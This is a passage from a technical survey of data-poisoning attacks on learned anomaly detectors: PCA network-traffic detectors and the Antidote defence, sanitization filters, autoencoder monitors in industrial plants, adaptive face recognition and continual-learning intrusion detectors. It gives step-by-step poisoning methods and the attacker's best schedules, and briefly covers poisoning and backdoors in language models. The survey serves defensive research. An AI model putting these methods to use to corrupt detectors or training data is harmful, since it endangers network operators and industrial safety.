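The paper compares this schedule with a single-period attack, which needs an immediate traffic increase of about 18% to reach a false negative rate of 50%. It does not specify the kind of attacker for the 18% figure, but it is probably the locally informed one, since the gradual attack used the same method. Nelson contrasts the 18% with "only a 5% average traffic increase spread across three weeks". That sounds like a total of 5%, which would contradict the growth rate of 1.05.

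The table compares the attacks if traffic compounds. It gives total chaff as a percentage of one clean week's traffic on the same links, and ignores the limits on link capacity:

| Attack | False negative rate | Largest weekly increase | Traffic above clean level in the last week | Total chaff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single period | 50% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 5% growth, 3 weeks | 50% | 5% | 16% | 31% |
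| 2% growth, 10 weeks | Over 50% | 2% | 22% | 117% |
| 15% growth, 3 weeks | Over 70% | 15% | 52% | 99% |

The 5% schedule ends almost as far above the clean level as the single-period attack but uses about 1.7 times as much chaff over the three weeks. The attacker mainly gains smaller weekly increases. An operator who compares each week with the one before sees an increase of 5% instead of 18%, which is much easier to mistake for ordinary growth, but one who compares the third week with the last clean week sees an increase of 16%.

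Some of the group's claims about chaff are therefore hard to accept as written. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* says that gradual attacks "significantly reduce chaff volume", and the 2009 paper says they need far less chaff. This could be true of the first week, or if the growth rate applied to the chaff and the attacker started with little. If traffic compounds, the claim is wrong for total chaff and only slightly true of the last week. Nelson's thesis repeats much of that passage but refers instead to "almost unnoticeable increases in weekly traffic volumes", which describes the advantage better.

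The 2% schedule uses even more chaff in total, although the attacker may have passed 50% before the tenth week. The 15% schedule is hardly stealthy, because by the third week the links carry about one and a half times as much traffic as before the attack. That increase should be obvious on a graph of traffic volume, whether or not the detector flags it.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the 18% comes from real traffic and the 5% schedule from simulated traffic. The difference between 16% and 18% is too small to mean anything across two data sets. A fairer test would have applied a single-period attack to the simulated traffic with the same 16% of chaff and the same self-filtering. If that attack had also reached 50%, the two earlier weeks of poisoning would have given the attacker only smaller steps.

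The closest thing to such a test is the first week of the 15% schedule, which is in effect a single-period attack because a clean detector faces a 15% increase all at once. The filter rejected a higher share of this chaff than on the slower schedules, where it rejected about 5%. Small steps therefore helped the chaff get past the filter, but the published results don't show how much this contributed to the final false negative rate.

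### What the experiment can support

Rubinstein and colleagues knew that stationary traffic was unrealistic, but argued that using it made their result stronger, because a detector should do best when normal traffic never changes. A detector that fails under those conditions will probably also fail on real traffic, where it has to distinguish poisoning from ordinary drift.

This is a good argument that the weakness is real, but it is weaker evidence of how fast an attack would work. Stationary traffic also helps the attacker, who can plan each week's volume precisely, and no unrelated change in the traffic shifts the normal directions from week to week. On the real network, such changes might undo some of the poisoning, but they might also hide it or make the detector so unreliable that the attacker needs less of it. The three-week figure therefore applies to the simulation and is not a forecast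 for a working network.

The floods were also artificial. Every test attack had the same size, whatever the flow's normal volume, and came from a single entry point. Rubinstein and colleagues took this procedure from earlier research so that their results would be comparable, but they acknowledge that treating a single volume as anomalous for every flow is a drawback. The false negative rates are most useful for comparing a poisoned detector with a clean one. They do not measure the chance that a particular real flood would succeed, since a much larger flood would leave a larger remainder and a smaller one might pass without any poisoning.

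The traffic percentages refer to total traffic on the links that a flow crosses, which also carry other flows. If the target is a mouse flow, chaff that adds 5% to the links could be many times the flow's own normal volume. An operator with separate records for each flow might notice it immediately, but the detector in the experiment uses only the link totals.

Finally, the experiment covers one network of 12 sites and one family of detectors, and those detectors have problems even without an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues examined a week of traffic from Abilene and a second backbone network, Geant, and found PCA difficult to tune well enough for practical use. According to the 2009 paper, they also showed that the results can depend heavily on the number of normal directions, and that routing failures can distort those directions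 much as chaff does. Some of the damage in the poisoning experiment may therefore come from PCA's general sensitivity to unusual data, and a less sensitive detector might not fail as quickly.

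## What happened when the detector rejected more of the poison

Rubinstein and colleagues built Antidote, a detector less sensitive to poisoning, and attacked it with the same four growth schedules. It differs from the PCA detector only in how it estimates the normal directions and the threshold.

### Directions chosen by a robust measure of spread

PCA picks the direction along which the data have the largest standard deviation, so a few bursts of chaff can decide the result. Antidote picks the direction with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD), which a small minority of extreme values can move only so far. It uses PCA-Grid, an algorithm that Croux and colleagues published in 2007:

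1. Centre the data on the spatial median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements.
2. Choose a candidate direction and work out how far along it each measurement lies.
3. Compute the MAD of those positions.
4. Do the same for other candidates and keep the direction with the largest MAD.
5. Remove the variation along that direction and start again, until there are enough directions.

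PCA can calculate its directions exactly, but no efficient method does this for the MAD, so PCA-Grid has to search. It tries a series of angles between its best direction so far and each of the 54 link axes, then searches again over a narrower range of angles. PCA-Grid resisted poisoning best of several algorithms of this kind the group tried. The heavy chaff turned PCA's first direction sharply towards the target flow, but turned PCA-Grid's only slightly.

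The new directions also removed a weakness unrelated to poisoning. An attacker could flood the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles almost unnoticed under PCA, but under PCA-Grid a flood on either one leaves a large remainder.

### A threshold that chaff cannot easily raise

Large remainders are more common in the Abilene data than the PCA detector's threshold assumes. Antidote therefore fits a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, using the median and MAD of the squared remainders. If the operator wants to flag a share $\beta$ of normal measurements, the threshold is

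$$Q = \text{median} + \frac{\ln\left(1/(2\beta)\right)}{\ln 2}\times\text{MAD}$$

For $\beta = 0.1\%$, this is about 9.0 MADs above the median, compared with 4.6 for a normal distribution. The heavier tails reduce false alarms. The resistance to poison comes from the median and the MAD, so a normal distribution fitted with them would also have it.

### Why Antidote needs both parts

The earlier example with two traffic volumes shows what happens if an operator changes only one part. The attacker adds chaff with a variance of 10 to route B and then sends a flood of 10 units. Suppose, for simplicity, that a robust estimate ignores the chaff completely:

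| Directions | Threshold | Remainder from the flood | Threshold value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 4.5 | 8.5 | Missed |
| Ordinary | Robust | 4.5 | 7.3 | Missed |
| Robust | Ordinary | 9.7 | 9.9 | Missed |
| Robust | Robust | 9.7 | 3.6 | Caught |

A robust threshold alone fails because the normal direction has already turned towards B. Honest variation on the busy route A now falls in the remainder, and this variation alone is enough to produce a threshold of 7.3. Robust directions alone narrowly fail because they leave the chaff in the remainder, where it inflates an ordinary threshold.

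Another reason to change both the PCA method and the threshold formula was that, on the real traffic, the old formula greatly underestimated the spread of the remainders PCA-Grid leaves, so it would have flagged too much normal traffic.

### Results for one poisoned week

In the single-period tests, Antidote missed about half as many floods as PCA at any level of chaff. PCA missed 28% when the locally informed attacker added 10% extra traffic, so Antidote would have missed roughly 14%.

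On clean traffic, Antidote performed slightly worse than PCA across all possible thresholds, but with 5% extra traffic it was better. At 10%, it did better for most of the 144 flows, and on the flows where PCA still did better, both detectors were nearly perfect. Joseph and colleagues report that Antidote also has a significantly lower false positive rate when poisoned. They are presumably comparing the two detectors at the same detection rate, since a poisoned PCA detector raises few alarms of any kind at its own threshold.

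The globally informed attack did the most damage to PCA but the least to Antidote. Its chaff exploits the way PCA computes directions, so this result is weak evidence of what an equally well-informed attacker could do with chaff designed for Antidote. Random chaff, which was not very effective against PCA, did no better or worse against Antidote.

### The four schedules again

For the gradual attack, Rubinstein and colleagues used the same simulated traffic and locally informed chaff as before:

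| Growth per week | Misses, PCA | Misses, Antidote | Chaff rejected, PCA | Chaff rejected, Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rise slowly | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 5% | About 9–10% |
| 2% | Over 50% by the tenth week | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 5% | About 9–10% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peak after a few weeks, then fall | About 5% | Rises steeply |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | Peak after a few weeks, then fall | High at first, then about 5% | Rises steeply |

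On the two fast schedules, Antidote discarded most of the chaff within a few weeks, and the attack became less effective even though the attacker kept sending more chaff. The PCA detector did the opposite at 15% growth.

On the slow schedules, Antidote still let in about 91% of the chaff, compared with 95% for PCA, so both trained on nearly the same amount of poison. Yet at 2% growth, PCA missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, while Antidote missed less than a fifth. Higher rejection cannot explain much of that difference, so most of Antidote's protection must come from how little the accepted chaff moves a robust model.

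### The feedback loop

In the PCA detector, each dose of chaff that gets through makes the next model more tolerant, so a larger dose can follow. Antidote starts in the same way, but then the loop reverses:

1. The current detector accepts most of a small dose of chaff.
2. The next model hardly moves, because its estimates depend little on a minority of unusual measurements.
3. The attacker sends a larger dose. It meets almost the same detector as before and stands out more.
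4. Self-filtering discards more of the chaff.
5. The next model trains on cleaner data and moves back towards its original state, so a still larger dose stands out even more.

The one-number example from earlier, with 10% poison and a target at 6, shows both loops. The poison starts at 3 and moves up by a fixed percentage each period:

| Growth per period | Mean and standard deviation: target passes after | Median and MAD: detector first rejects the poison in |
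|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57 periods | Period 19 |
| 2% | 29 periods | Period 10 |
| 5% | 13 periods | Period 5 |
| 15% | 5 periods | Period 3 |

Under the median rule, the threshold stays at 3.57 until the poison passes it. The detector then flags all the poison, and the threshold falls back to 3. How fast the poison grows affects how long the attacker keeps this small gain, but not its size. In the traffic experiment, the amount of chaff varied from one interval to the next, so rejection rose over several weeks instead of jumping to 100%.

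### The attacker's best schedule

The fastest of the four schedules worked best against the PCA detector for an attacker who cared only about speed, and continuing had no downside. With Antidote, an attacker who keeps increasing the dose eventually loses the gains from earlier doses.

An attacker could respond by increasing the poison quickly and sending the flood in the week when misses peak. An attacker who knows the algorithm could estimate that week by simulating the detector. The later decline in misses protects the network only if the attacker waits too long, so the height of the peak matters more than the decline.

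An attacker can instead increase the poison slowly and then stop. In the one-number example, an attacker who holds the poison just below 3.57 can keep the threshold there for as long as the supply of poison lasts. The 1% and 2% schedules came closest to this. They became steadily more effective against Antidote and eventually seemed to level off. But all four schedules kept increasing the poison until the end, so the experiment did not test an attacker who stops at the most useful level.

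Antidote limits what a patient attacker can achieve through poisoning but doesn't prevent it completely. Even a success rate somewhat below 20% might be useful to an attacker who can try more than once.

### When rejecting more data helps

It is tempting to conclude that a detector should simply reject more. But what matters is how much poison remains relative to honest data. If the attacker supplies a share $v$ of the data, and the filter keeps a share $a_p$ of the poison and $a_h$ of the honest data, the ratio of poison to honest data after filtering is

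$$\frac{v}{1-v}\times\frac{a_p}{a_h}$$

For the sphere with a fixed radius, this is also the new limit on how far the attacker can move the centre, in radii, provided that the filter discards honest points at random. With 10% poison, the limit without filtering is 0.111 radii, and different filters change it as follows:

| Poison discarded | Honest data discarded | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.058 radii |
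| 50% | 50% | 0.111 radii |
| 10% | 30% | 0.143 radii |

The real limit can be higher, because a moving sphere discards mainly the honest points that pull it back hardest.

Tests in other fields show that filters differ widely on this measure. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes poison that teaches a language model to refuse certain requests. A common suggestion is to discard the training examples that the model fits worst, since poison should be harder to learn. In a set of 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, discarding the worst-fitting half removed only 48% of the poison. The poisoned share therefore rose slightly, to 1.04%, and the operator lost half of the honest data. The paper suggests that the poison was probably not hard to fit because the model could already refuse requests.

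*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a much better filter. It protects a system that recognises spoken commands from poison containing a trigger sound, such as a clap or a whistle. In most cases it removed over 98% of the poison, and it never removed more than 8% of the honest data. That cuts the ratio of poison to honest data to about a fiftieth of what it was. But a few dozen remaining poisoned examples were enough to make the attack's success rate jump, while accuracy on ordinary commands stayed near 95%. Limiting the poisoned share therefore doesn't protect well enough against attacks that need only a small absolute number of examples.

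### What rejection costs

The most direct drawback of higher rejection is more false alarms. The gradual test of Antidote measured misses and rejected chaff but not false alarms, so it shows only the benefit.

Rejection also removes events that are rare but normal. Suppose a company runs a two-hour backup every night, which takes up 168 of the week's 2,016 five-minute intervals, or about 8%. PCA may learn the backup as normal, but a robust method gives little weight to a pattern that appears in so few intervals. It may flag the backup every night, delete it from the training data, and flag it again the next week. From the traffic volumes alone, it cannot distinguish the backup from chaff sent at the same times.

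The same mechanism slows adaptation. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* points out that an intrusion detector may classify traffic from a newly installed network application as malicious, and that operators should retrain on exactly these samples. A self-filtering detector discards them instead and may never learn the new traffic unless a person intervenes.

An attacker can also provoke rejection on purpose. When the traffic detector flags an interval, the operator deletes all the network's measurements for that interval, including those of legitimate traffic. An attacker could therefore send conspicuous chaff during busy hours until the training data contain mostly quiet ones. The next detector might then raise alarms whenever the network is busy, and an operator who gets too many alarms may loosen the threshold or switch the detector off. Locally informed chaff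 could have a similar effect by accident, since the attacker sends it when traffic is above average.

Researchers have studied this less than poison that gets through. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, mention in a footnote that an attacker might place poison so that the defender throws out particularly good data. They leave this possibility out of their own attacks, and the omission favours the defender.

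### Attacks that pass the filter

Koh and colleagues tested five filters that remove unusual examples before someone trains a two-class classifier, such as a spam filter. The attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data and wants the classifier to make as many mistakes as possible. Each filter discards the most suspicious 5% of each class:

| Filter | What it discards | How the poison passes |
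|---|---|---|
| Distance | Points far from the mean of their class | The attacker keeps every point within the allowed distance |
| Slab | Points far from that mean along the line between the two class means | The attacker keeps every point within the slab |
| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Many similar points give the model a reason to fit them |
| Main directions | Points that leave a large remainder, as in PCA | Many similar points pull a main direction towards themselves |
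| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The points are each other's neighbours |

The poison affects what counts as normal for the last three filters, a weakness they share with the detectors in earlier sections. Clustering the poison exploits this without making the attack less effective. Koh and colleagues prove that for common linear classifiers with a fixed filter of a suitable shape, copies of just two points, one in each class, can achieve any result that many different points can. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to the copies.

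The attacker then has to find the best places for the poison. One of the paper's methods improves the points step by step. The other two start by choosing a "decoy", a bad model the attacker wants the defender to end up with, then look for acceptable points that push training towards it. This can make the attack much faster. The step-by-step method took 286 minutes to raise a spam filter's error rate to 17%, while the faster of the two decoy methods took 27 seconds.

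The best attack raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five data filters the defender used. It did less damage to two image classifiers, raising the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% and having no noticeable effect on handwritten digits. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text data are more vulnerable because they have more dimensions and their classes are harder to separate.

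If all the poison passes a filter that discards 5% of each class, the filter removes only honest data, and the amount of poison per 100 honest examples rises from 3 to about 3.2. Filtering still helps because it restricts where the attacker can put the poison. Without the distance filter, the attacker could change the model arbitrarily. The share of poison rejected is therefore a poor measure of protection on its own.

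These attacks assume that the attacker knows the clean data, the test data and the training method. The loss filter reduced the damage considerably if the defender trained with a different loss function or stopped after one pass through the data. Such changes did not help the other four filters.

At 3% poison, the attacker hardly needed to move the filter itself, but moving it made a large difference when the poison equaled 30% of the clean data. On the handwritten digits, the step-by-step attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points if it treated the filter as fixed, and by 7.5 if it accounted for the filter's movement. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had found an even larger gap in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). With the same amount of poison and a filter that used the true class means, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. When the filter estimated the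 means from poisoned data, their strongest attack raised the error by 39 points.

This fits the theory for the sphere, where attackers also benefit from moving the filter mainly when they supply a large share of the data. It suggests that an operator would gain more from a filter fitted to independent clean data than from a stricter one fitted to suspect data.

### More recent attempts to filter poison

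Filtering looked promising at first because many attacks took no account of it. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues found in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) that removing outliers worked against attacks that aimed only for maximum damage. It worked less well against more restricted attacks, such as changing only the labels of existing examples, because those leave the inputs looking normal.

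Recent attackers build in that restriction deliberately. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a number, such as those that monitor aircraft engines. Its attack balances the damage from each poisoned point against the point's risk of being detected. A cautious attacker uses more points and makes each less extreme, which takes little extra effort if one security flaw gives access to many identical sensors. The attack got past existing defences although the attacker did not know which one the victim used.

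In some cases, the defended model did worse than one with no defence. Most of these defences also require the operator to estimate in advance how much of the data is poison, and a wrong estimate can harm the model even when there is no attack. The paper's method, BayesClean, avoids the need for an estimate by rejecting points according to how uncertain the model is about its predictions. It did better than earlier defences when attacks were stealthy and used many poisoned points.

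Malware detectors have the same problem. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested its attack against six defences, most of which look for some visible abnormality in the poison. Some reduced the attack's success in particular cases, but none consistently stopped it, because the poisoned files are valid Windows programs that closely resemble normal training samples.

Results for language models are at least as discouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 honest ones. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every training example.

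According to Koh and colleagues, a better outlier detector may not solve this, because anomaly detectors work well for errors that occur independently and poisoners can coordinate. Even a filter that knows the honest distribution perfectly has to accept values that honest data sometimes take. An attacker can put all the poison at one such value, to one side of the mean. Each point is then plausible on its own, and only the number of them is suspicious.

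A filter that uses each record's arrival time could look for this coordination. Koh and colleagues trace the term "data sanitization" to a 2008 paper by Cretu and colleagues, who assumed that over a long enough period, an attack appears only in "small and relatively confined time intervals". Gradual poisoning is designed to break that assumption.

### The worst attack on Antidote

Nelson's thesis leaves open which attack would damage Antidote most. Nelson thought it unlikely that any attack could disable the detector completely, given its robust estimates, but called for further work on attacks designed against it. The question still seems open. Koh and colleagues attacked a filter based on main directions, but that filter computed them in the ordinary way, without robust estimates like Antidote's.

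The result for random chaff suggests where an attacker might start. This chaff adds a constant amount $\theta$ in roughly half of the intervals, and half is the MAD's breakdown point. If $\theta$ is much larger than the flow's normal variation, the volumes form two equal groups $\theta$ apart, with the median between them and every volume about $\theta/2$ from it. The standard deviation is then about $0.5\theta$ and the scaled MAD about $0.74\theta$, so the MAD increases more than the standard deviation, even though it is the robust measure. If the chaff is in only 45% of the intervals and clean volumes are normally distributed, the scaled MAD cannot exceed about four times its clean value, however large $\theta$ is.

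Antidote's protection therefore depends on chaff appearing in well under half of intervals. An attacker who sends a little chaff half of the time and increases it slowly might restore the loop that defeated PCA. Such chaff would also raise average traffic, and random chaff did only limited damage in the single-week tests. The gradual experiment did not test this attack because it used only locally informed chaff.

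## Experiments on industrial, intrusion and biometric detectors

Gradual poisoning defeated a PCA detector on simulated network traffic, but other learned detectors may be harder to poison. The most direct tests on other detectors used neural networks that monitor industrial plants. A first study found these networks hard to poison, but some of the same researchers later poisoned them in most of the cases they tried. Other experiments cover face recognition and newer intrusion detectors, but in several of them the poison never grew from one retraining period to the next.

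### How an autoencoder monitors a plant

The controller in an industrial plant operates pumps and valves according to sensor readings, so an attacker who falsifies those readings can make a tank overflow, as in the water treatment tests. A detector can catch the attack if it has learned how the plant's signals normally behave together.

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The compressed version is too small to hold every detail, so the network must learn regularities, for example that the level rises while the inlet is open. It reconstructs familiar signals well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector's score, called the residual, is the largest gap between any signal and its reconstruction. To avoid false alarms from brief spikes, such detectors usually raise an alarm only if the residual stays above a threshold for several measurements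 in a row.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) was the first study of poisoning against autoencoders that retrain on a plant's own data. The attacker has replaced or reprogrammed a sensor, and the controller and the detector both receive the same false readings. The attacker also knows the model, its settings and the retraining schedule. The detector uses self-filtering. Its threshold is fixed, unlike the one in the worked example, so the attacker can only change what the network learns.

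### Two ways to build the poison

The simpler method is interpolation, which uses a series of signals between the normal one and the one the attacker eventually wants the detector to accept:

1. Compute a signal halfway between the normal signal and the planned attack.
2. Check whether the current detector would accept it. If not, try a smaller step.
3. If so, inject it and let the detector retrain.
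4. Start the next step from the signal just accepted, and try a larger step.
5. Stop when the detector accepts the attack itself, or when the steps have become negligibly small.

This attack is gradual poisoning without a fixed growth rate. The attacker looks for the largest step the latest detector will accept, like the attacker in the worked example who always puts the poison right at the threshold. An attacker who knows the detector can compute the whole series in advance on a copy and send only the signals that will pass.

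The second method uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity alters another. A poisoned signal affects the residual of the planned attack only indirectly, by changing the network's weights during training. The method therefore works backwards through training, undoing one weight update at a time, to calculate how each point of the poisoned signal affects the residual. It then adjusts the signal to reduce that residual. In the 2020 experiments, one step took about 67 seconds on the kind of detector normally used in plants, compared with 1.2 seconds for interpolation.

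With either method, the poisoned signal has to be much longer than the attack. The detector processes the data in short overlapping windows, so each false reading appears in several windows and has to look plausible in all of them.

### The first results: hard to poison

Kravchik and Shabtai began with artificial waves that ran from -1 to 1, and set the threshold at 0.2. The planned attack raised the signal for a short time. When the network processed a long stretch of signal at once, both methods could train it to accept attacks of up to 0.4. Reaching 0.4 took more poisoned data than clean training data. Poisoning for larger attacks set off an alarm, either on the poison or on clean data that the researchers had set aside for checking.

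With short overlapping windows, the result depended on where in the wave the attack came. The gradient method did fairly well at the lowest point and on the slope. At the peak, neither method could train the detector to accept any significant attack. This matters because an attacker often needs a reading above the normal maximum to trigger a response from the controller.

The researchers then used recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks, of which ten were suitable for the test. Many of these pushed a reading far outside its normal range. In one, a level sensor read 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1.

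Neither poisoning method could make the detector accept any of the ten attacks at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the attacks down, four went undetected, with at most two poison injections each. Three of these four failed once the detector also modelled two more related signals. The fourth had needed no poison because its scaled-down version was already below the threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, neither method could get it past the detector.

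The paper concludes that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated" and are more robust to poisoning than neural networks for images or malware. It suggests that this is because signals from a physical process have a strong internal structure, and because the networks are so small that changing their weights to fit an attack also spoils their predictions on clean data. But the study tested only one detector design and did not run comparable attacks on images or malware, so the evidence for the comparison across fields is weaker than the evidence for SWaT.

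### Later results: often possible

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, used the same two methods and reached a different result. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended that work to more plants. They tested seven of the ten SWaT attacks, all of which falsify a tank's water level. For interpolation, the table shows how many doses of poison each attack needed, depending on how many consecutive measurements the detector read at a time:

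| SWaT attack | False water level | Threshold | 2 measurements | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | Jumps too high | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 16 | Falls slowly | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 31 | Drops too low | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| 32 | Jumps too high | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 33 | Jumps too high | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
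| 36 | Drops too low | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 settings and the gradient method in 20. Both also poisoned most versions of a detector for two water distribution systems, one simulated (BATADAL) and one a physical testbed (WADI). On artificial waves with a normal range of 1, the detector learned to accept increases of 0.3 to 0.5 even at the peak, and up to 0.9 at the lowest point.

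These results directly contradict the 2020 study on attacks 33 and 36, for which both studies modelled the same four signals. In 2020, neither method could get the detector to accept even a reduced version of either attack, but in the later work one or two doses were enough at the shortest window.

The later papers do not cite the 2020 results, so they offer no explanation. One plausible reason is that the researchers produced the attacks differently. The 2020 study used the recorded attacks, while the later ones applied similar changes to stretches of normal training data, because the recordings contain the false readings but not the true ones. In an attack made this way, the signals the attacker leaves alone look just like the training data, so the detector has less to relearn. The later studies also left out three attacks on pressure and flow sensors, two of them far larger than any of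 the others.

The threshold of 0.2 also helped the attacker, because it was four times as high as this detector needed. Kravchik and colleagues found that a threshold as low as 0.05 caused no false positives on the SWaT data. A working plant may need a higher threshold than a fixed data set, because its signals drift.

Detectors with stricter thresholds were consistently harder to poison. At a threshold of 0.2, attacks 3 and 16 needed only one or two doses at any window length, but attack 16 mostly failed at 0.1. Longer windows usually raised the number of doses needed and had little effect on ordinary detection. As the window grew from 1 measurement to 40, the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.846 to 0.824.

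Running a short-window and a long-window detector side by side also made poisoning harder. The attacker needed 62 doses to get both detectors to accept an attack of 0.5 on an artificial wave, compared with 8 and 5 doses when each detector ran alone.

The number of doses also shows whether an attack was gradual. The detector retrained after each dose, so an attack that needed only one took a single period. One that took 39 doses was clearly gradual, and would last nine months if the plant retrained weekly. Kravchik and colleagues observed that, with unlimited time, their methods could teach the detector to accept almost any attack on artificial waves. They consider such long attacks impractical, because changes in the plant would undo the poison and an operator would be more likely to notice. They still credit the detectors with "a certain inherent robustness", since attackers often needed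 more poison than there was training data. That description fits the results on artificial waves better than those on SWaT, where the attacks were easier.

### A plant that reacts to the poison

Recorded data don't capture how a plant responds to a false reading. The controller opens or closes valves, which changes the other signals and may expose the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues therefore ran four attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 quantities that the controllers can adjust. Each attack falsified one sensor and was meant to force the plant to shut down only after the false readings had ended.

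The attack on the plant was much harder to prepare because the plant could react differently to the same false reading at different times, and a dose of poison could shut it down early and ruin the attack. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict a shutdown. They injected poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was low, typically below 40%, and attacked only when it was above 80%. They used interpolation because the gradient method was too erratic.

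All four attacks then succeeded:

| Attack | Doses of poison | Alerts without poison | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 349 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The seven remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. Poisoning also made the plant easier to shut down in tests of the third attack, where the same false readings caused more shutdowns after four doses than after none.

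An attacker can poison the detector even when the plant responds, but only with a good simulator and a lot of time to experiment. The timing in those tests also favoured the attacker, because the four doses fell within 63 simulated hours. A detector would have to retrain more than once a day for each dose to reach a newly trained model. With weekly retraining, the same attack would take about a month, and the predictions would have to stay accurate throughout.

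All of these attacks begin after the detector is in service. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) instead examines contamination of the normal data from which engineers first build a detector. The paper argues that studies of online poisoning do not fully cover this case. Poison in the initial data does not have to increase gradually, because no earlier detector screens it.

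### Faces that update themselves

A face recognition system compares new images with one or more stored samples of each user's face, called templates. Because faces change with age, hairstyle and lighting, some systems update the templates automatically. *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* (2020) describes the traditional method, in which the system measures the distance between a new image and the user's templates and adds the image to the templates if the distance is below an update threshold. A retrained intrusion detector follows the same cycle.

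The damage from a single false sample depends on how the system uses the gallery. Suppose the system accepts any face within a distance of 1 of at least one stored sample. An attacker who adds a sample at distance 0.9 extends the accepted region to 1.9 in that direction, and a second sample 0.9 farther out extends it to 2.8. The user's genuine images do not shrink the region, because the system checks each stored sample separately. If the system instead compares faces with the mean of a gallery that holds nine genuine samples at the same point, the first false sample moves the centre by only 0.09. The traditional method also estimates the update threshold from the gallery, so false samples might loosen the threshold as well.

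*Biometric Backdoors* (2019) tested gradual poisoning on several face recognition pipelines. The attack aims to give the attacker lasting access under the victim's identity. It can work even when the attacker does not know the model and can submit only a few samples. Against some especially weak classifiers, a single injected sample could give success rates of over 40%, so the attacker may not need several rounds.

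When the attack takes several samples, it can be detected from the direction in which they move the template. Each poisoned sample has to move it towards the attacker, while genuine changes in a face should vary more. The paper's defence measures the angle between successive updates and treats a run of similar directions as suspicious. On a single sample, its equal error rate was about 7%, meaning that at one setting it misses 7% of poisoned samples and rejects 7% of genuine ones. After two samples, it caught more than 99% of attacks. This is roughly what two independent checks would achieve, since both would miss only about 0.5% of attacks (7% of 7%).

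This test has memory, and it works much faster here than it would on weekly network data. An attacker with only a few samples has to take large steps, which stand out from the ordinary variation in a user's face. An attacker who could submit hundreds of samples could take smaller steps and would be harder to detect. Rejecting 7% of genuine updates also makes the system adapt more slowly to real changes in a face.

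### Intrusion detectors that learn continually

Many recent intrusion detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of normal traffic and known attacks. When such a model trains only on new attacks, it tends to get worse at detecting the old ones. One remedy is a replay buffer, a store of earlier examples that the operator mixes into every later round of training.

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested what happens when an attacker can alter this buffer. They divided CICIDS2017, a public set of labelled network traffic, into four batches that the detector learned one after another. With a clean buffer, the detector classified more than 99.9% of the test traffic correctly.

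The first attack gave every example in the buffer a wrong label. Even when the buffer held only 1% of the earlier data, accuracy fell to 0.5%, a drop too large to overlook. A detector with no buffer scored the same, and the two attack types in the final batch make up about 0.5% of the test traffic. The false labels therefore seem to have erased nearly everything the detector had learned before that batch.

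The second attack was a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a certain pattern appears. The attacker altered the packet timings in some stored examples and labelled those examples harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, yet in six of the nine measurements the detector let through at least 95% of the attack traffic that carried the timing pattern. The other three gave impossible success rates of 150% to 220%, which Ariffin and colleagues attribute to an estimation method that breaks down when few samples carry the pattern or when the same attack type is chosen twice.

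Neither attack increased the poison over time. The researchers fixed the size of the buffer at 1%, 5% or 10% of the earlier data and poisoned it again after each batch. The attacker had no need to add poison gradually, because it writes directly to the buffer and no detector screens the changes. This attacker is more powerful than one who can only send traffic. The result matters for gradual poisoning mainly because it shows how long poison can last. A detector retrained weekly recovers after one clean week, but a buffer can keep old poison in the training data for every new model.

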